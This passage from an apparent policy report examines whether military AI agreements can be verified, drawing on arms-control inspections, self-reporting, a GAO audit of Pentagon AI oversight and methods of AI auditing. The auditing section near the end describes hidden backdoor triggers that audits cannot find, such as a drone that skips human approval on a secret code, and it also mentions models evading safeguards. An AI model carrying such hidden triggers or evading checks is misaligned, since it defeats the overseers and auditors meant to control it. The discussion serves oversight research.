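A technology can move between these groups. When the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles in 1964, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans asked to inspect both kinds of facility, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets had become larger and stayed on their pads, so the United States stopped asking for inspections and the first strategic arms agreements followed. Coe and Vaynman attribute the agreements to better satellites. Vaynman co-wrote both papers, and the explanations are compatible, but for AI the satellite explanation suggests waiting for better sensors, while the other suggests getting states to build or deploy the technology differently.

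In the late 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union tried to ban anti-satellite weapons, but a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Soviet negotiators kept asking for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States insisted that the Shuttle was not a weapon but couldn't find an acceptable way to prove it.

### Missiles: counting objects

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The missiles were small and mobile, so they were hard to track by satellite. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, but American officials eventually realised they couldn't accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors could have visited plants working on stealth and radar.

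The final treaty had a narrower scheme. Each side listed its missiles and their locations, and the other side's inspectors checked the list and watched the destruction of 2,692 missiles in all. Short-notice visits followed, up to 20 a year for three years, then 15 a year for five and 10 a year for another five. Each side could also keep up to 30 inspectors outside the gates of one of the other's missile plants. All inspections ended in 2001. Vaynman and Volpe see this phase-out as a way to limit the damage from long observation of military sites.

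Inspectors at Soviet bases had to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe how they used a detector that measured neutrons coming from the warheads. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so the pattern of neutrons showed which missile it was without anyone opening it. In terms of the inequality, the detector raised *p* and barely changed *M*.

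The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 and its successor, New START, which took effect in 2011, dealt with long-range weapons that both sides meant to keep, so the inspectors' job was to count them. New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two governments exchanged full data twice a year and notified each other when weapons moved. Each could make 18 inspections a year, 10 of them at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the inspectors chose a missile, the hosts removed its nose cone, and the inspectors counted the objects inside. The hosts could cover these objects to hide their design.

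Random selection gave inspectors a good chance of catching violations in only a few visits. If one missile in ten had carried an illegal extra warhead, ten random checks would have found at least one of them about 65% of the time. The calculation works because a missile will still have the same warheads the day after inspectors check it.

The system depended on both governments continuing to take part. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency process in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts. The treaty had already used its only extension, of five years, and it expired in February 2026.

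### Chemicals: the right to demand a visit

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers a technology whose military and civilian uses are much harder to tell apart. A plant that makes pesticide can use some of the same ingredients and equipment as one that makes nerve agent. Each member state declares its weapons and the facilities that make or use listed chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check those declarations, and in a typical year before the pandemic they inspected about 240 industrial sites. They also verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, which finished in July 2023.

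The convention provides for *challenge inspections* of sites that a state hasn't declared. Any member can demand one anywhere on another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop a request it considers frivolous or abusive, but only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The accused state may get as little as 12 hours' warning of the team's arrival. Once the team arrives in the country, the state has to bring it to the site's perimeter within 36 hours and give it access inside within 108 hours of arrival.

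Those 108 hours, or four and a half days, are partly for negotiating what the team will see. The rules provide for *managed access*, which lets the inspected party hide secrets that are irrelevant to the inspection. The host can cover equipment, log off computers, and limit chemical analysis to whether listed chemicals are present. Vaynman and Volpe explain that pressure for limits like these came largely from industry. Few military units handle chemical weapons, but industries across the economy use chemicals, and companies wanted to protect their trade secrets.

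No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection in almost 30 years. The threat of one may have deterred some cheating. But a government that demands an inspection and finds nothing will look foolish, may reveal what its spies had told it, and can expect the other state to demand an inspection in return. An AI agreement that depended on similar requests would probably face the same problem.

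### Nuclear material: quantity and time

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons don't divert material from civilian nuclear programmes to make them. These checks, called *safeguards*, have unusually exact targets. A *significant quantity* is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses. That amount is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235.

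The agency also sets a goal for how soon it should detect the loss of that much, based on how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts. The goal is one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium still inside used reactor fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors use cameras, seals and their own measurements, and they check each plant's books with a simple sum:

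unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

Accounting alone can't show that no plutonium has been stolen from a large reprocessing plant. Such a plant might handle 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year. If its measurements are uncertain by 1%, the records could be off by 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, even if nothing was stolen. The agency compensates with more frequent checks and closer surveillance.

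It also can't find material that a state never declared. Before 1991, Iraq did secret nuclear work at Tuwaitha, a site inspectors visited regularly. The agency later drew up an additional protocol that lets inspectors visit more places, often with 24 hours' notice and sometimes with only two hours'.

States accept nuclear inspections, according to Vaynman and Volpe, because nuclear technology is so isolated from the rest of their military. A tour of a reactor reveals little about the host's tanks or aircraft. Inspecting military bases is harder to accept because checking compliance can also expose military secrets. Coe and Vaynman note that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none at the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Access to those bases would have given the United States useful information for bombing them.

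### Software

Military AI appears to have the worst combination of the two features. The same kind of model can sort hospital scans and drone video, and armed forces want AI in everything from payroll to missile defence. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that formal controls on military AI face "insurmountable challenges", but their evidence is indirect. AI isn't among their 24 cases because they studied weapons and the vehicles that carry them, and left out technologies that only make other weapons work better. The cases do include drones, which fall in the dead zone.

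Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth give practical reasons why military AI is harder to restrict and inspect than older weapons in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a report from the Center for a New American Security. Every soldier can understand a ban on gas, but a ban on AI would be like a promise in the 1890s to fight without industry. A missile with clever software can look exactly like one without it. If a permitted system differs from a forbidden one only in its software, a state could install the forbidden version across its whole force after the inspectors left, much faster than it could build missiles.

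Older methods of inspection stop working under these conditions. The IAEA can set a one-month goal for detecting missing plutonium because turning plutonium into bomb parts takes at least days and often weeks. Switching a system from supervised to unsupervised mode might take a minute, so inspectors would have to be there all the time. Random checks also lose their value if a system can run different code the day after it passes. Copying is an even bigger problem, because the IAEA detects diversion by looking for missing material, and nothing is missing when an engineer copies a model. Copying also means that a state can't prove it has deleted every copy of a program, whereas it can destroy a missile in front of witnesses.

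Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, add that inspectors of older weapons could rely on physical measurements that any trained expert could repeat. They find no equivalent for AI. Some researchers try to work out how a model operates from its internal calculations, but these methods are not yet conclusive enough for all experts to accept the results, let alone experts working for a rival state.

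The CNAS report has four suggestions for states that want limits anyway:

- **Inspect the software.** Continuous monitoring could raise an alarm whenever the code changed, or engineers could build the permitted code into chips that nobody can rewrite. But an alarm has its own danger. If a navy installed a harmless fix on the eve of a crisis, its rival might take the alert as a sign of attack.
- **Limit the hardware.** States worried about swarms of small armed drones could ban all small armed drones, clever or not. Cold War treaties did something similar when they banned whole classes of missile, because it was too hard to tell which ones had nuclear warheads. The cost is that states also give up weapons they didn't mind.
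- **Limit behaviour.** Rules could say how close an uncrewed ship may come to other ships. Any navy could see a breach, whatever program was steering. Nobody outside could see a breach of a rule about AI in nuclear command.
- **Limit computing power.** This depends on whether outsiders can track the chips.

The second and third suggestions look the strongest, since they don't require anyone to read code, but neither covers the Shenzhen understanding very well. It concerns an order inside a command system, and such an order has no special hardware and often no visible behaviour.

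Scharre and Lamberth's history gives reasons both to expect that understanding to hold and to doubt it. The understanding involves only two powers, which helps, and they find that an agreement's legal status has made little difference to whether states keep it. But rules that allowed a weapon in some circumstances and forbade it in others, such as the interwar limits on submarines and on bombing cities, broke down in wartime. A rule that software may help with any operation but may not launch a major one is the same kind of rule.

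### What outsiders can still observe

The sceptical case is strongest against checking a finished program. The German arms-control researcher Thomas Reinhold has instead looked for points throughout an AI system's development where controls could apply. Engineers gather data, train a model, test it, connect it to weapons or headquarters, and send out updates, and then people use it. The code is hard to inspect at every stage, but most stages also require things other than code.

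Training a large model takes chips and electricity. Connecting a model to a weapon takes radios, wiring and control stations, some of which a visitor could see without learning how the model works. Updates need a channel and someone with authority to send them, and tests and exercises need ranges, aircraft and crews. An observer couldn't learn from any of this what a program will do, but a state that wanted to hide a forbidden system would have to hide all of it, along with the people who built the system. The defection of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law exposed weapons work that years of outside monitoring had missed.

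A weapon's observed effects can also sometimes show whether a person approved a shot. People need at least about a fifth of a second to react to a simple signal, and much longer to make a decision. If an air-defence battery fires a twentieth of a second after its radar first picks up a target, no person approved that particular shot. A slower response doesn't show that someone did, because software can be programmed to delay firing. Nor does the response time show whether an officer had authorised the automatic mode in advance.

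Those who think AI agreements could be verified mostly have modest or narrow measures in mind. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University in Sweden, compares how intensive verification is across arms-control agreements and finds that it only partly tends to rise with a weapon's danger. It suggests starting AI governance at the lighter end, with reporting duties and checks that begin when a developer crosses some threshold. Deep access to systems or training data would be much harder to get. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) works through several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions. Such work mostly concerns the development of powerful models, where inspectors can watch buildings and chips, which they could not do to check a rule about who gives an order.

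An article in War on the Rocks proposes four questions to ask about any AI deal: what the parties must observe, who must reveal it, what else they would reveal in doing so, and whether the parties would detect a violation in time for that to be useful. Under the Shenzhen understanding, they would most likely detect a violation only after the strike.

### After detection

In January 1961, while governments were arguing about how to detect secret nuclear tests, the American strategist Fred Iklé published "After Detection—What?" in *Foreign Affairs*. He thought they were neglecting what would happen after a violation was detected. A year earlier, in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) had argued that the risk of detection won't deter a state unless it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains.

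In the inequality, Iklé's question is about *L*, the cheat's loss. With *G* at 3 and *L* at 2, inspectors had to catch 60% of violations. If the cheat expects only a few angry speeches, *L* might be 0.5, and inspectors would have to catch about 86%. Inspections at the factory in the example could catch no more than 80% before becoming too intrusive to accept, so the deal no longer works, even though the inspections are as good as ever. Weaker punishment requires more intrusive inspection, which rivals are least willing to accept.

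Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, summarises the responses to cheating that Iklé considered. World opinion would do little because people soon forget. Restorative measures, which return the military balance to where it would have been without the agreement, are a poor deterrent because a cheat who expects nothing worse has little to lose. Punitive measures leave the cheat worse off, but they require the injured state to spend more on defence and face a more intense arms race, which democracies in particular may be unwilling to do.

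Iklé also wanted evidence that the public would accept as authoritative and impartial, but often there isn't any. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on a country's edge, facing outward, and this one was deep inside. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking spacecraft, which the treaty permitted. Although nobody disputed that the radar existed, the government didn't admit the violation until 1989. The INF Treaty ended in a similar argument. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew from the treaty five years later.

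Uncertain evidence gives every government a reason to delay its response. In the earlier example of an inspection with false alarms, an alarm raised the chance of a violation from 20% to 60%. A cabinet would then have to decide whether to break up an agreement over an accusation that had a 40% chance of being wrong. Its allies might be even less willing to act. Roberts describes how the Reagan administration's claims that the Soviet Union and its allies were using toxic "yellow rain" in Asia failed to convince many friendly governments and damaged American credibility for years. Roberts also suspects that some governments find it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to join in a punishment. States that a violation doesn't threaten have little reason to help enforce the rule.

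Even a firm finding can bring slow and mild consequences. OPCW investigators reported in April 2020 that Syria's air force had used sarin and chlorine at the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The members suspended Syria's voting rights a year after the report. The United States responded much faster when sarin killed dozens of people at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. It fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base within three days, because it was already convinced by its own intelligence and didn't need other states to agree.

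Violations of a rule about human control would usually be more ambiguous than any of these. The accused government could produce an officer who says he gave the order and a log with his name in it. It could also blame a malfunction, and that might be true. The War on the Rocks article suggests agreeing in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what will follow, which would prevent some disputes. But no public account of the Shenzhen understanding includes a definition of a breach or any agreed consequences.

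The injured side also has few good ways to respond. If Beijing concluded that American software had launched a strike by itself, the obvious way to restore the balance would be to give Chinese software the same freedom, which would make the next crisis more dangerous for China too. To win support for anything stronger, Beijing would have to publish its evidence, which would probably be intercepted messages. The Americans would immediately change their codes, so Beijing might well decide to keep quiet and go on listening.

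## What self-reported compliance shows

States that refuse inspectors will often agree to report on themselves. A self-report might be a yearly form, a published policy or a minister's answer in parliament. Most of the public information governments have about one another's AI principles comes from these reports.

A self-report carries information only if some violators wouldn't file the same one. If every complying state files a clean report, then:

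likelihood ratio of a clean report = 1 ÷ (share of violators that also file one)

If all compliant states report compliance but only half of violators do, a compliant state is twice as likely as a violator to make such a report. An observer who initially saw a 20% chance of violation should lower that estimate to about 11% after a state reports compliance.

Violators have a reason to hold back when lying is risky. Let *B* be what a state gains from a false report, *q* the chance that someone exposes it, and *F* what exposure would cost. Lying pays as long as:

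B > q × F

A claim to "review new weapons responsibly" is too vague for anyone to prove false, so *q*, the chance of exposure, is zero. "Our lawyers reviewed all nine systems we fielded last year" is specific enough to be false, but exposing the lie still requires someone who can contradict it, such as a parliamentary committee, an ally or a lawyer who has resigned. Exposure must also do the violator enough harm to deter lying. If a false report is worth 1 to a violator and exposure would set it back 5, it will lie unless *q* is at least 20%. If exposure would set it back only 0.5, it will lie even when it is sure to be caught.

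Observers can usually believe a government's admission of failure with much less checking than a claim of compliance would need, because a government seldom has a reason to invent its own failures.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

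The Soviet Union had one of those vetoes and was also one of the treaty's three official keepers. Within about two years of signing, it began a large expansion of its biological weapons work. Much of this work took place inside Biopreparat, which was nominally a maker of civilian drugs and vaccines. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. Foreign governments suspected some of it but badly underestimated its size.

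In April 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory, but they had no access to the city. The Soviet account was detailed, and Soviet doctors presented it in person to American audiences in 1988. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson was among the Western scientists who found it plausible. He could not take a team to Sverdlovsk to map where the victims had been until after the Soviet Union collapsed. The team's 1994 paper in *Science* showed that most of them had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. The detail in the Soviet account eventually made it possible to refute, but by then the account had helped conceal the leak for more than a decade.

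In 1986, members agreed to exchange information about their biological activities every year, and they began in 1987. The Soviet Union took part but left out its weapons programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. In its declaration for 1992, Russia acknowledged an offensive programme that had lasted until March of that year.

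The Soviet government faced few consequences for any of this. Britain and the United States raised Pasechnik's evidence with it in private, and a 1992 agreement on mutual visits collapsed within a few years, before any Western team had inspected the Russian military laboratories. In the inequality, *q* was small and *F* was smaller than the treaty's negotiators must have hoped.

From 1995, members negotiated a verification protocol that would have required declarations of relevant sites, visits to them and investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of biodefence laboratories and drug companies. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, they thought the inspections were too weak to deter cheating but still revealed more than the United States could accept. Because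 the talks worked by consensus, the American refusal was enough to stop them. CBW Events (2025), a service that reports on the treaty's meetings, notes that without the consensus rule the negotiators could have continued, as several delegates wanted.

Weeks later, in September 2001, the *New York Times* revealed that the United States had secretly built a small germ plant from commercial parts and worked on a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. Washington called the projects defensive, but critics pointed out that the American yearly returns hadn't mentioned them. Journalists exposed this omission while the projects were still recent, whereas exposing the Soviet omission had required a defector and the fall of a government.

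### What the yearly returns contain now

The returns are still the treaty's main source of routine information. They cover research centres, biodefence programmes, disease outbreaks, publication of research, legislation, past weapons programmes and vaccine plants. Each return is due by 15 April and covers the previous calendar year.

Participation has grown but is far from complete. Members filed 106 returns in 2023 and 113 in 2024, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025). By 12 September 2025, 108 of the 189 members (57%) had filed that year's return, according to *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), a background paper by the BWC Implementation Support Unit, the UN office that supports the treaty. The office has four staff, and collecting returns is only part of its work.

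*BWC confidence-building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, identifies weaknesses besides low participation. The completeness and accuracy of the returns are in doubt, few people analyse them, and many are closed to the public because each state decides whether to publish its own. A closed return is harder to contradict because the scientists who might spot an omission never see it.

The forms have not changed since 2011. According to CBW Events, proposals to improve them face a dilemma because simpler forms would attract more states but contain less information, while more demanding forms might put states off. Most delegations already accept that the returns aren't detailed enough to judge whether a state is complying.

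Even if every state filed returns, several could still be running secret programmes, as the Soviet Union did while filing its own. Returns can still help a state that means to comply find its own problems. To fill one in, a government has to find out which laboratories it has, and ministries that seldom talk to each other have to share information. If this reveals a problem, the government filing the return learns more from it than other states do.

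States are still trying to strengthen the treaty by consensus. Russian procedural objections ended the December 2025 annual meeting on the day it opened, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025). A working group has been drafting recommendations on verification and six other subjects. By mid-August 2026, delegates had provisionally agreed on 90.6% of the text, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), but any state can reopen the agreed parts if delegates fail to agree on the whole text. Iran and Russia have raised the most objections, and the United States has questioned the wording on "legally-binding" verification. The group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026.

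### What states report about military AI

Military AI has no reporting system as organised as the biological returns. States that endorse the Political Declaration need only give outsiders "appropriate information", and there seems to be no public register of what they have released. Endorsing states held a first plenary meeting in Maryland in March 2024 and set up working groups, but these were for sharing practice among themselves.

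Most of what states publish is policy. Britain's Ministry of Defence, for example, issued the directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* in November 2024. It requires the ministry's main branches to name senior officers responsible for AI. A foreign reader can learn from it who should review British systems, but not how many systems those officers have reviewed or sent back.

In Resolution 79/239, the UN General Assembly also asked states what opportunities and challenges they saw in military AI, and the Secretary-General published the replies in 2025. The replies helped show where states disagree, but the question wasn't meant to check compliance. A government could answer it at length without mentioning any of its own systems.

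The closest thing to a progress report comes from five regional consultations that Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands organised in 2025, where states described their national policies and what they considered good practice. In *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, a summary by a UN research institute, Afina writes that states "reported tangible progress since 2024" on national strategies, defence frameworks, procurement and legal review. The executive summary presents this as a finding about regions and names no state. Such a claim is hard to contradict because no particular government has made it.

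Legal reviews of new weapons ought to be an easier case, because many states are already required to conduct them. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires members to determine whether a new weapon would break international law. More than 170 states, including China, have joined the protocol. The United States has not, but its own rules have required similar reviews since 1974. Researchers usually count only about 20 states known to have a regular review process.

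Fewer still publish anything about the results. The protocol doesn't require them to, and a full review would reveal what a weapon can do. Britain and Australia have published accounts of how their reviews work. The United States has released some individual reviews, mostly of fairly simple items such as ammunition. States have published almost nothing about their reviews of AI targeting software.

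Secrecy about weapons doesn't fully explain this. A ministry could publish yearly totals, say 12 systems reviewed and two sent back for changes, without describing any of them. Because the totals would be specific, a disgruntled lawyer or a parliamentary committee could contradict them. An office that reported 200 reviews and no rejections would also face questions about why it had rejected nothing.

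### How AI companies kept their promises

Nobody seems to have measured how well states keep their promises about military AI. The closest measured record of unchecked promises comes from AI companies. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as safety testing, security and research. The White House did not set up a system to check whether the companies kept these commitments.

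In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and three colleagues broke each commitment into specific points and scored the 16 companies on whether public evidence showed they had met each point. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft, with an average of 17%. Eleven companies scored zero on this commitment, so the other five averaged about 54%.

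These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Two companies that published nothing would both score zero, even if one had excellent security and the other had none. Disclosing too much about security can also help thieves. So the 17% is weak evidence that companies left their models unprotected, and much stronger evidence that the public couldn't tell whether they had.

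The companies face more outside pressure than armed forces do. Journalists, customers and former employees watch them, and they compete for a reputation for safety. Armed forces also have more reasons for secrecy. If a similar study scored the states that endorsed the Political Declaration on public evidence, most would probably do worse than 53%.

### What an American watchdog found

In early 2026 the Pentagon could have truthfully told an ally that it had a permanent council on Responsible AI, a plan with 64 parts and authority to employ ten specialists. Those facts would look good in a self-report. GAO's auditors spent two years examining what they meant in practice and published the results on 14 October 2026.

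The council is the main forum where the armed services and defence agencies coordinate their work on Responsible AI. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials at the Pentagon's central AI office, which runs the council, said they had other priorities. Four parts of the department had problems during the gap that they thought the council could have helped with, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes the findings at length. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating work under the plan, and the Air Force struggled to learn how others were setting up oversight. The council has since resumed meeting but still has no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet.

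In April 2026, records showed that 29 of the plan's 64 parts were unfinished. The central AI office had held authority since 2023 for ten specialist posts, including one for an AI ethicist. By February 2026 it had filled three, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation.

The department also lacked a complete count of its own AI uses. Officials told GAO in February 2026 that it had 378, but they were still collecting information and thought the true number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Other American agencies have to submit inventories of their AI uses, but the Defense Department is exempt, as GAO noted in a separate review of generative AI. Even an honest Pentagon report on all its AI could therefore be wrong.

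Between 12 June and 14 August 2025, GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department, including all the main armed services, two intelligence agencies and Cyber Command. Each answered questions about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, meaning software that carries out tasks with little supervision.

| Survey question | Answers from ten respondents |
|---|---|
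| Any step taken on governance for this project? | 10 had taken at least one |
| Oversight bodies set up in guidance? | 9 had done so or begun |
| Oversight activities set up in guidance? | 7 had taken steps |
| Project requirements in line with the Responsible AI tenets? | 4 said none were |
| Continuous monitoring once in use? | 7 said yes, 3 didn't know |
| Risks identified? | 6 said yes, 4 said no |

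The pattern fits the earlier distinction between procedure and conduct. Almost everyone had a committee or was setting one up, but fewer could say what their particular system had to do. "No risks identified" could come from a careful team that looked and found none, or from a careless one that didn't look.

Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, cautioned that some of the projects were at an early stage. Czyz also told NPR that the six tenets come from a memo, "not a department instruction" (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026), so officials who left them out of a project's requirements hadn't necessarily broken a rule. The January 2026 strategy has since given "Responsible AI" a second meaning, so a later survey using the phrase might measure something else.

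The sample covered only ten of at least 378 projects, and GAO warned that the results don't represent the whole department. Even if GAO had drawn the ten at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Officials were also describing their own projects, which is a reason to doubt the favorable answers most. An official who tells Congress's auditors that they don't know whether anyone will monitor a project is unlikely to be exaggerating.

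Another watchdog had found related problems two years earlier. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's* (2024) governance, published that November, concluded that the central AI office's roles were not clearly defined. The office's founding directive had been due by 1 June 2022 but was still a draft in June 2024. Officials blamed the amount of coordination needed and a shortage of staff to publish policies. The Inspector General had also planned to examine how the office bought AI, but left that for a possible later review because the basic policy was missing.

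In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the AI office down a level, so its head reports to the under secretary for research instead of directly to the deputy secretary. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this "an effective demotion". Supporters argue the change brings the office closer to the people who build things. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who ran its predecessor, thought the military would take it as a sign that AI was no longer a priority.

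### Whether anything follows

GAO can recommend changes but can't order them. It asked the Pentagon to give the council a charter and to address the staffing problem. The Pentagon agreed to both by email but had done neither as of 22 October, according to NPR. An older GAO recommendation, to set a timeline for identifying the Pentagon's AI workforce, was also still open, and the Pentagon had given no update on it by September 2025.

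In a January speech, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment." That is a defensible view of a military competition, but it also suggests that the penalty for an embarrassing finding, the *F* in the inequality, is fairly low inside the department at the moment.

Congress could require the companies that sell AI to the Pentagon to disclose more about their models. The Air Force told GAO that it couldn't see enough of the data and algorithms in proprietary models. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight of in-use models* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in October 2026. The bill would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have to report who has access to their model weights, attempts at theft or sabotage,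 and cases where a model evaded its safeguards or acted without being asked. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that their information was still accurate and complete.

These would still be self-reports, but much better ones than a speech about responsible innovation, because the subjects are specific, the deadlines make a late report visible, and knowingly lying to a federal agency is a crime in the United States. Their weakness is that if a company conceals a model's misbehaviour, the Pentagon may have no other way to find out unless an employee talks. Foreign governments would probably learn very little either way, since the reports would go to the Pentagon.

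### The disadvantage of being open

The GAO report is public, so a Chinese diplomat could cite the three filled posts or the missing council meetings whenever an American official mentions responsible AI. American diplomats have no equivalent Chinese report to cite.

China's military has internal oversight. The Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, has its own audit office and discipline commission. In July 2023 the department that buys the military's equipment publicly asked for tips about corruption in purchases going back to October 2017. Li Shangfu, who had run the department for most of that period and then became defence minister, was expelled from the Communist Party in 2024 for bribery. But these announcements concern corruption, and China seems to have published no finding on whether a military AI system was tested properly or whether its operators could overrule it.

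Independent researchers have found other sources of evidence. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare. He found that Chinese defence experts worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and whether commanders could trust the systems, much as their American counterparts do. An earlier CSET study, *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), identified 343 AI-related equipment contracts in Chinese military purchasing records from 2020. Such research can show what the military is buying and what its experts worry about, but not whether anyone acted on those worries.

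An observer can easily draw the wrong conclusion from this difference. In a hypothetical example, an open state has a watchdog that publishes a serious criticism in 70% of cases where the state is breaking its commitment and 20% of cases where it isn't. A closed state publishes nothing either way. The observer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that each state is breaking its commitment.

After a critical report, the observer's suspicion of the open state should rise to about 47%. If the watchdog looks and finds nothing serious, that suspicion should fall to about 9%. Suspicion of the closed state should stay at 20%, because no critical report would have appeared whatever the truth was. An observer who treats the lack of reports as if a watchdog had cleared the closed state would mistakenly lower the figure to 9%, less than half of what the evidence supports.

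The numbers also show that openness has a drawback, because the open state looks worse than the closed one after the critical report. A fair-minded observer should acknowledge this but not stretch the criticism beyond what GAO found, which was vacancies, missed meetings and unfinished plans. GAO did not investigate who gives the order for a major operation, so its report is very weak evidence about whether the United States is keeping the Shenzhen understanding. At most, it suggests that the Pentagon has few people whose job is to notice if software gradually takes over more of these decisions.

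A military's silence about its controls on AI does not show whether those controls are good or bad. Proving their quality would be difficult and could expose secrets. A military with excellent controls has secrets to protect, just as one with terrible controls does, so both stay silent. Silence can be more informative when proof is easy and free. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, sellers who can prove the quality of their goods at no cost will do so, starting with the best. Buyers then assume that the silent ones are below the best, so the second-best has a reason to prove its quality too, and so on until only the worst stays silent.

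This tempts an open state to publish less. Some American officials may well conclude that a report like GAO's helps China more than it helps Congress. But GAO's oversight also makes American statements more credible. If the Pentagon announced that its council now meets every month, an ally could give that some weight, because GAO has promised to check what the department does about its recommendations, and a false claim would risk public contradiction by the department's own government. The same announcement from Beijing about a Chinese council would have a likelihood ratio close to 1, even if it were true.

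## Auditing military AI systems and their records

An *audit* is an examination of a system, its records or its makers by someone other than those responsible for it. The conclusions an auditor can draw depend on the kind of access they have. GAO's auditors learned about the Pentagon's AI by reading its records and questioning its officials, which can show whether an office has staff or a team has listed its risks. An auditor has to examine a targeting program to find out what it will do, and needs a record of a particular strike to find out who ordered it.

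### From answers to inner workings

*Black-box access* is the least a host can offer. The auditor submits inputs, such as photographs of vehicles, and sees only the system's answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on evidence in AI audits, treats this as the minimum for an informative audit. It produces evidence about the actual system, works on any kind of model and reveals little of the owner's design. The paper also calls the results "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice."

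That may be reasonable for a bank's loan software, but it is much less safe for a weapon whose owner wants to deceive the auditor. Suppose a drone asks for approval before every shot unless its radio has received a secret code of 20 ones and zeros. There are about a million such codes, so an auditor who thought to test the radio and tried 10,000 of them would have about a 1% chance of finding the right one.

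In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued that auditors need two further kinds of access. Access to a model's inner workings, such as its weights and internal calculations, lets auditors attack it more effectively, study how it reaches its answers and retrain it to bring out hidden abilities. Access to the developer's documents, data and internal test results helps them judge how the model was built and decide where to look. In the drone example, someone reading the code might notice a line that compares radio signals with a stored number, or an engineer might mention it.

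Inspecting a model's inner workings doesn't always reveal what has been hidden in it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard assumptions in cryptography, whoever trains a model can hide a trigger that no practical number of queries will find. For some simple kinds of model, the trigger stays hidden even from an auditor who has the whole model and its training data. The people who planted it would still know about it, which is a good reason to interview staff as well as read code.

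More recent work has tried to specify how much confidence each amount of access can support. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe four levels of assurance for audits of the companies that build the most capable models:

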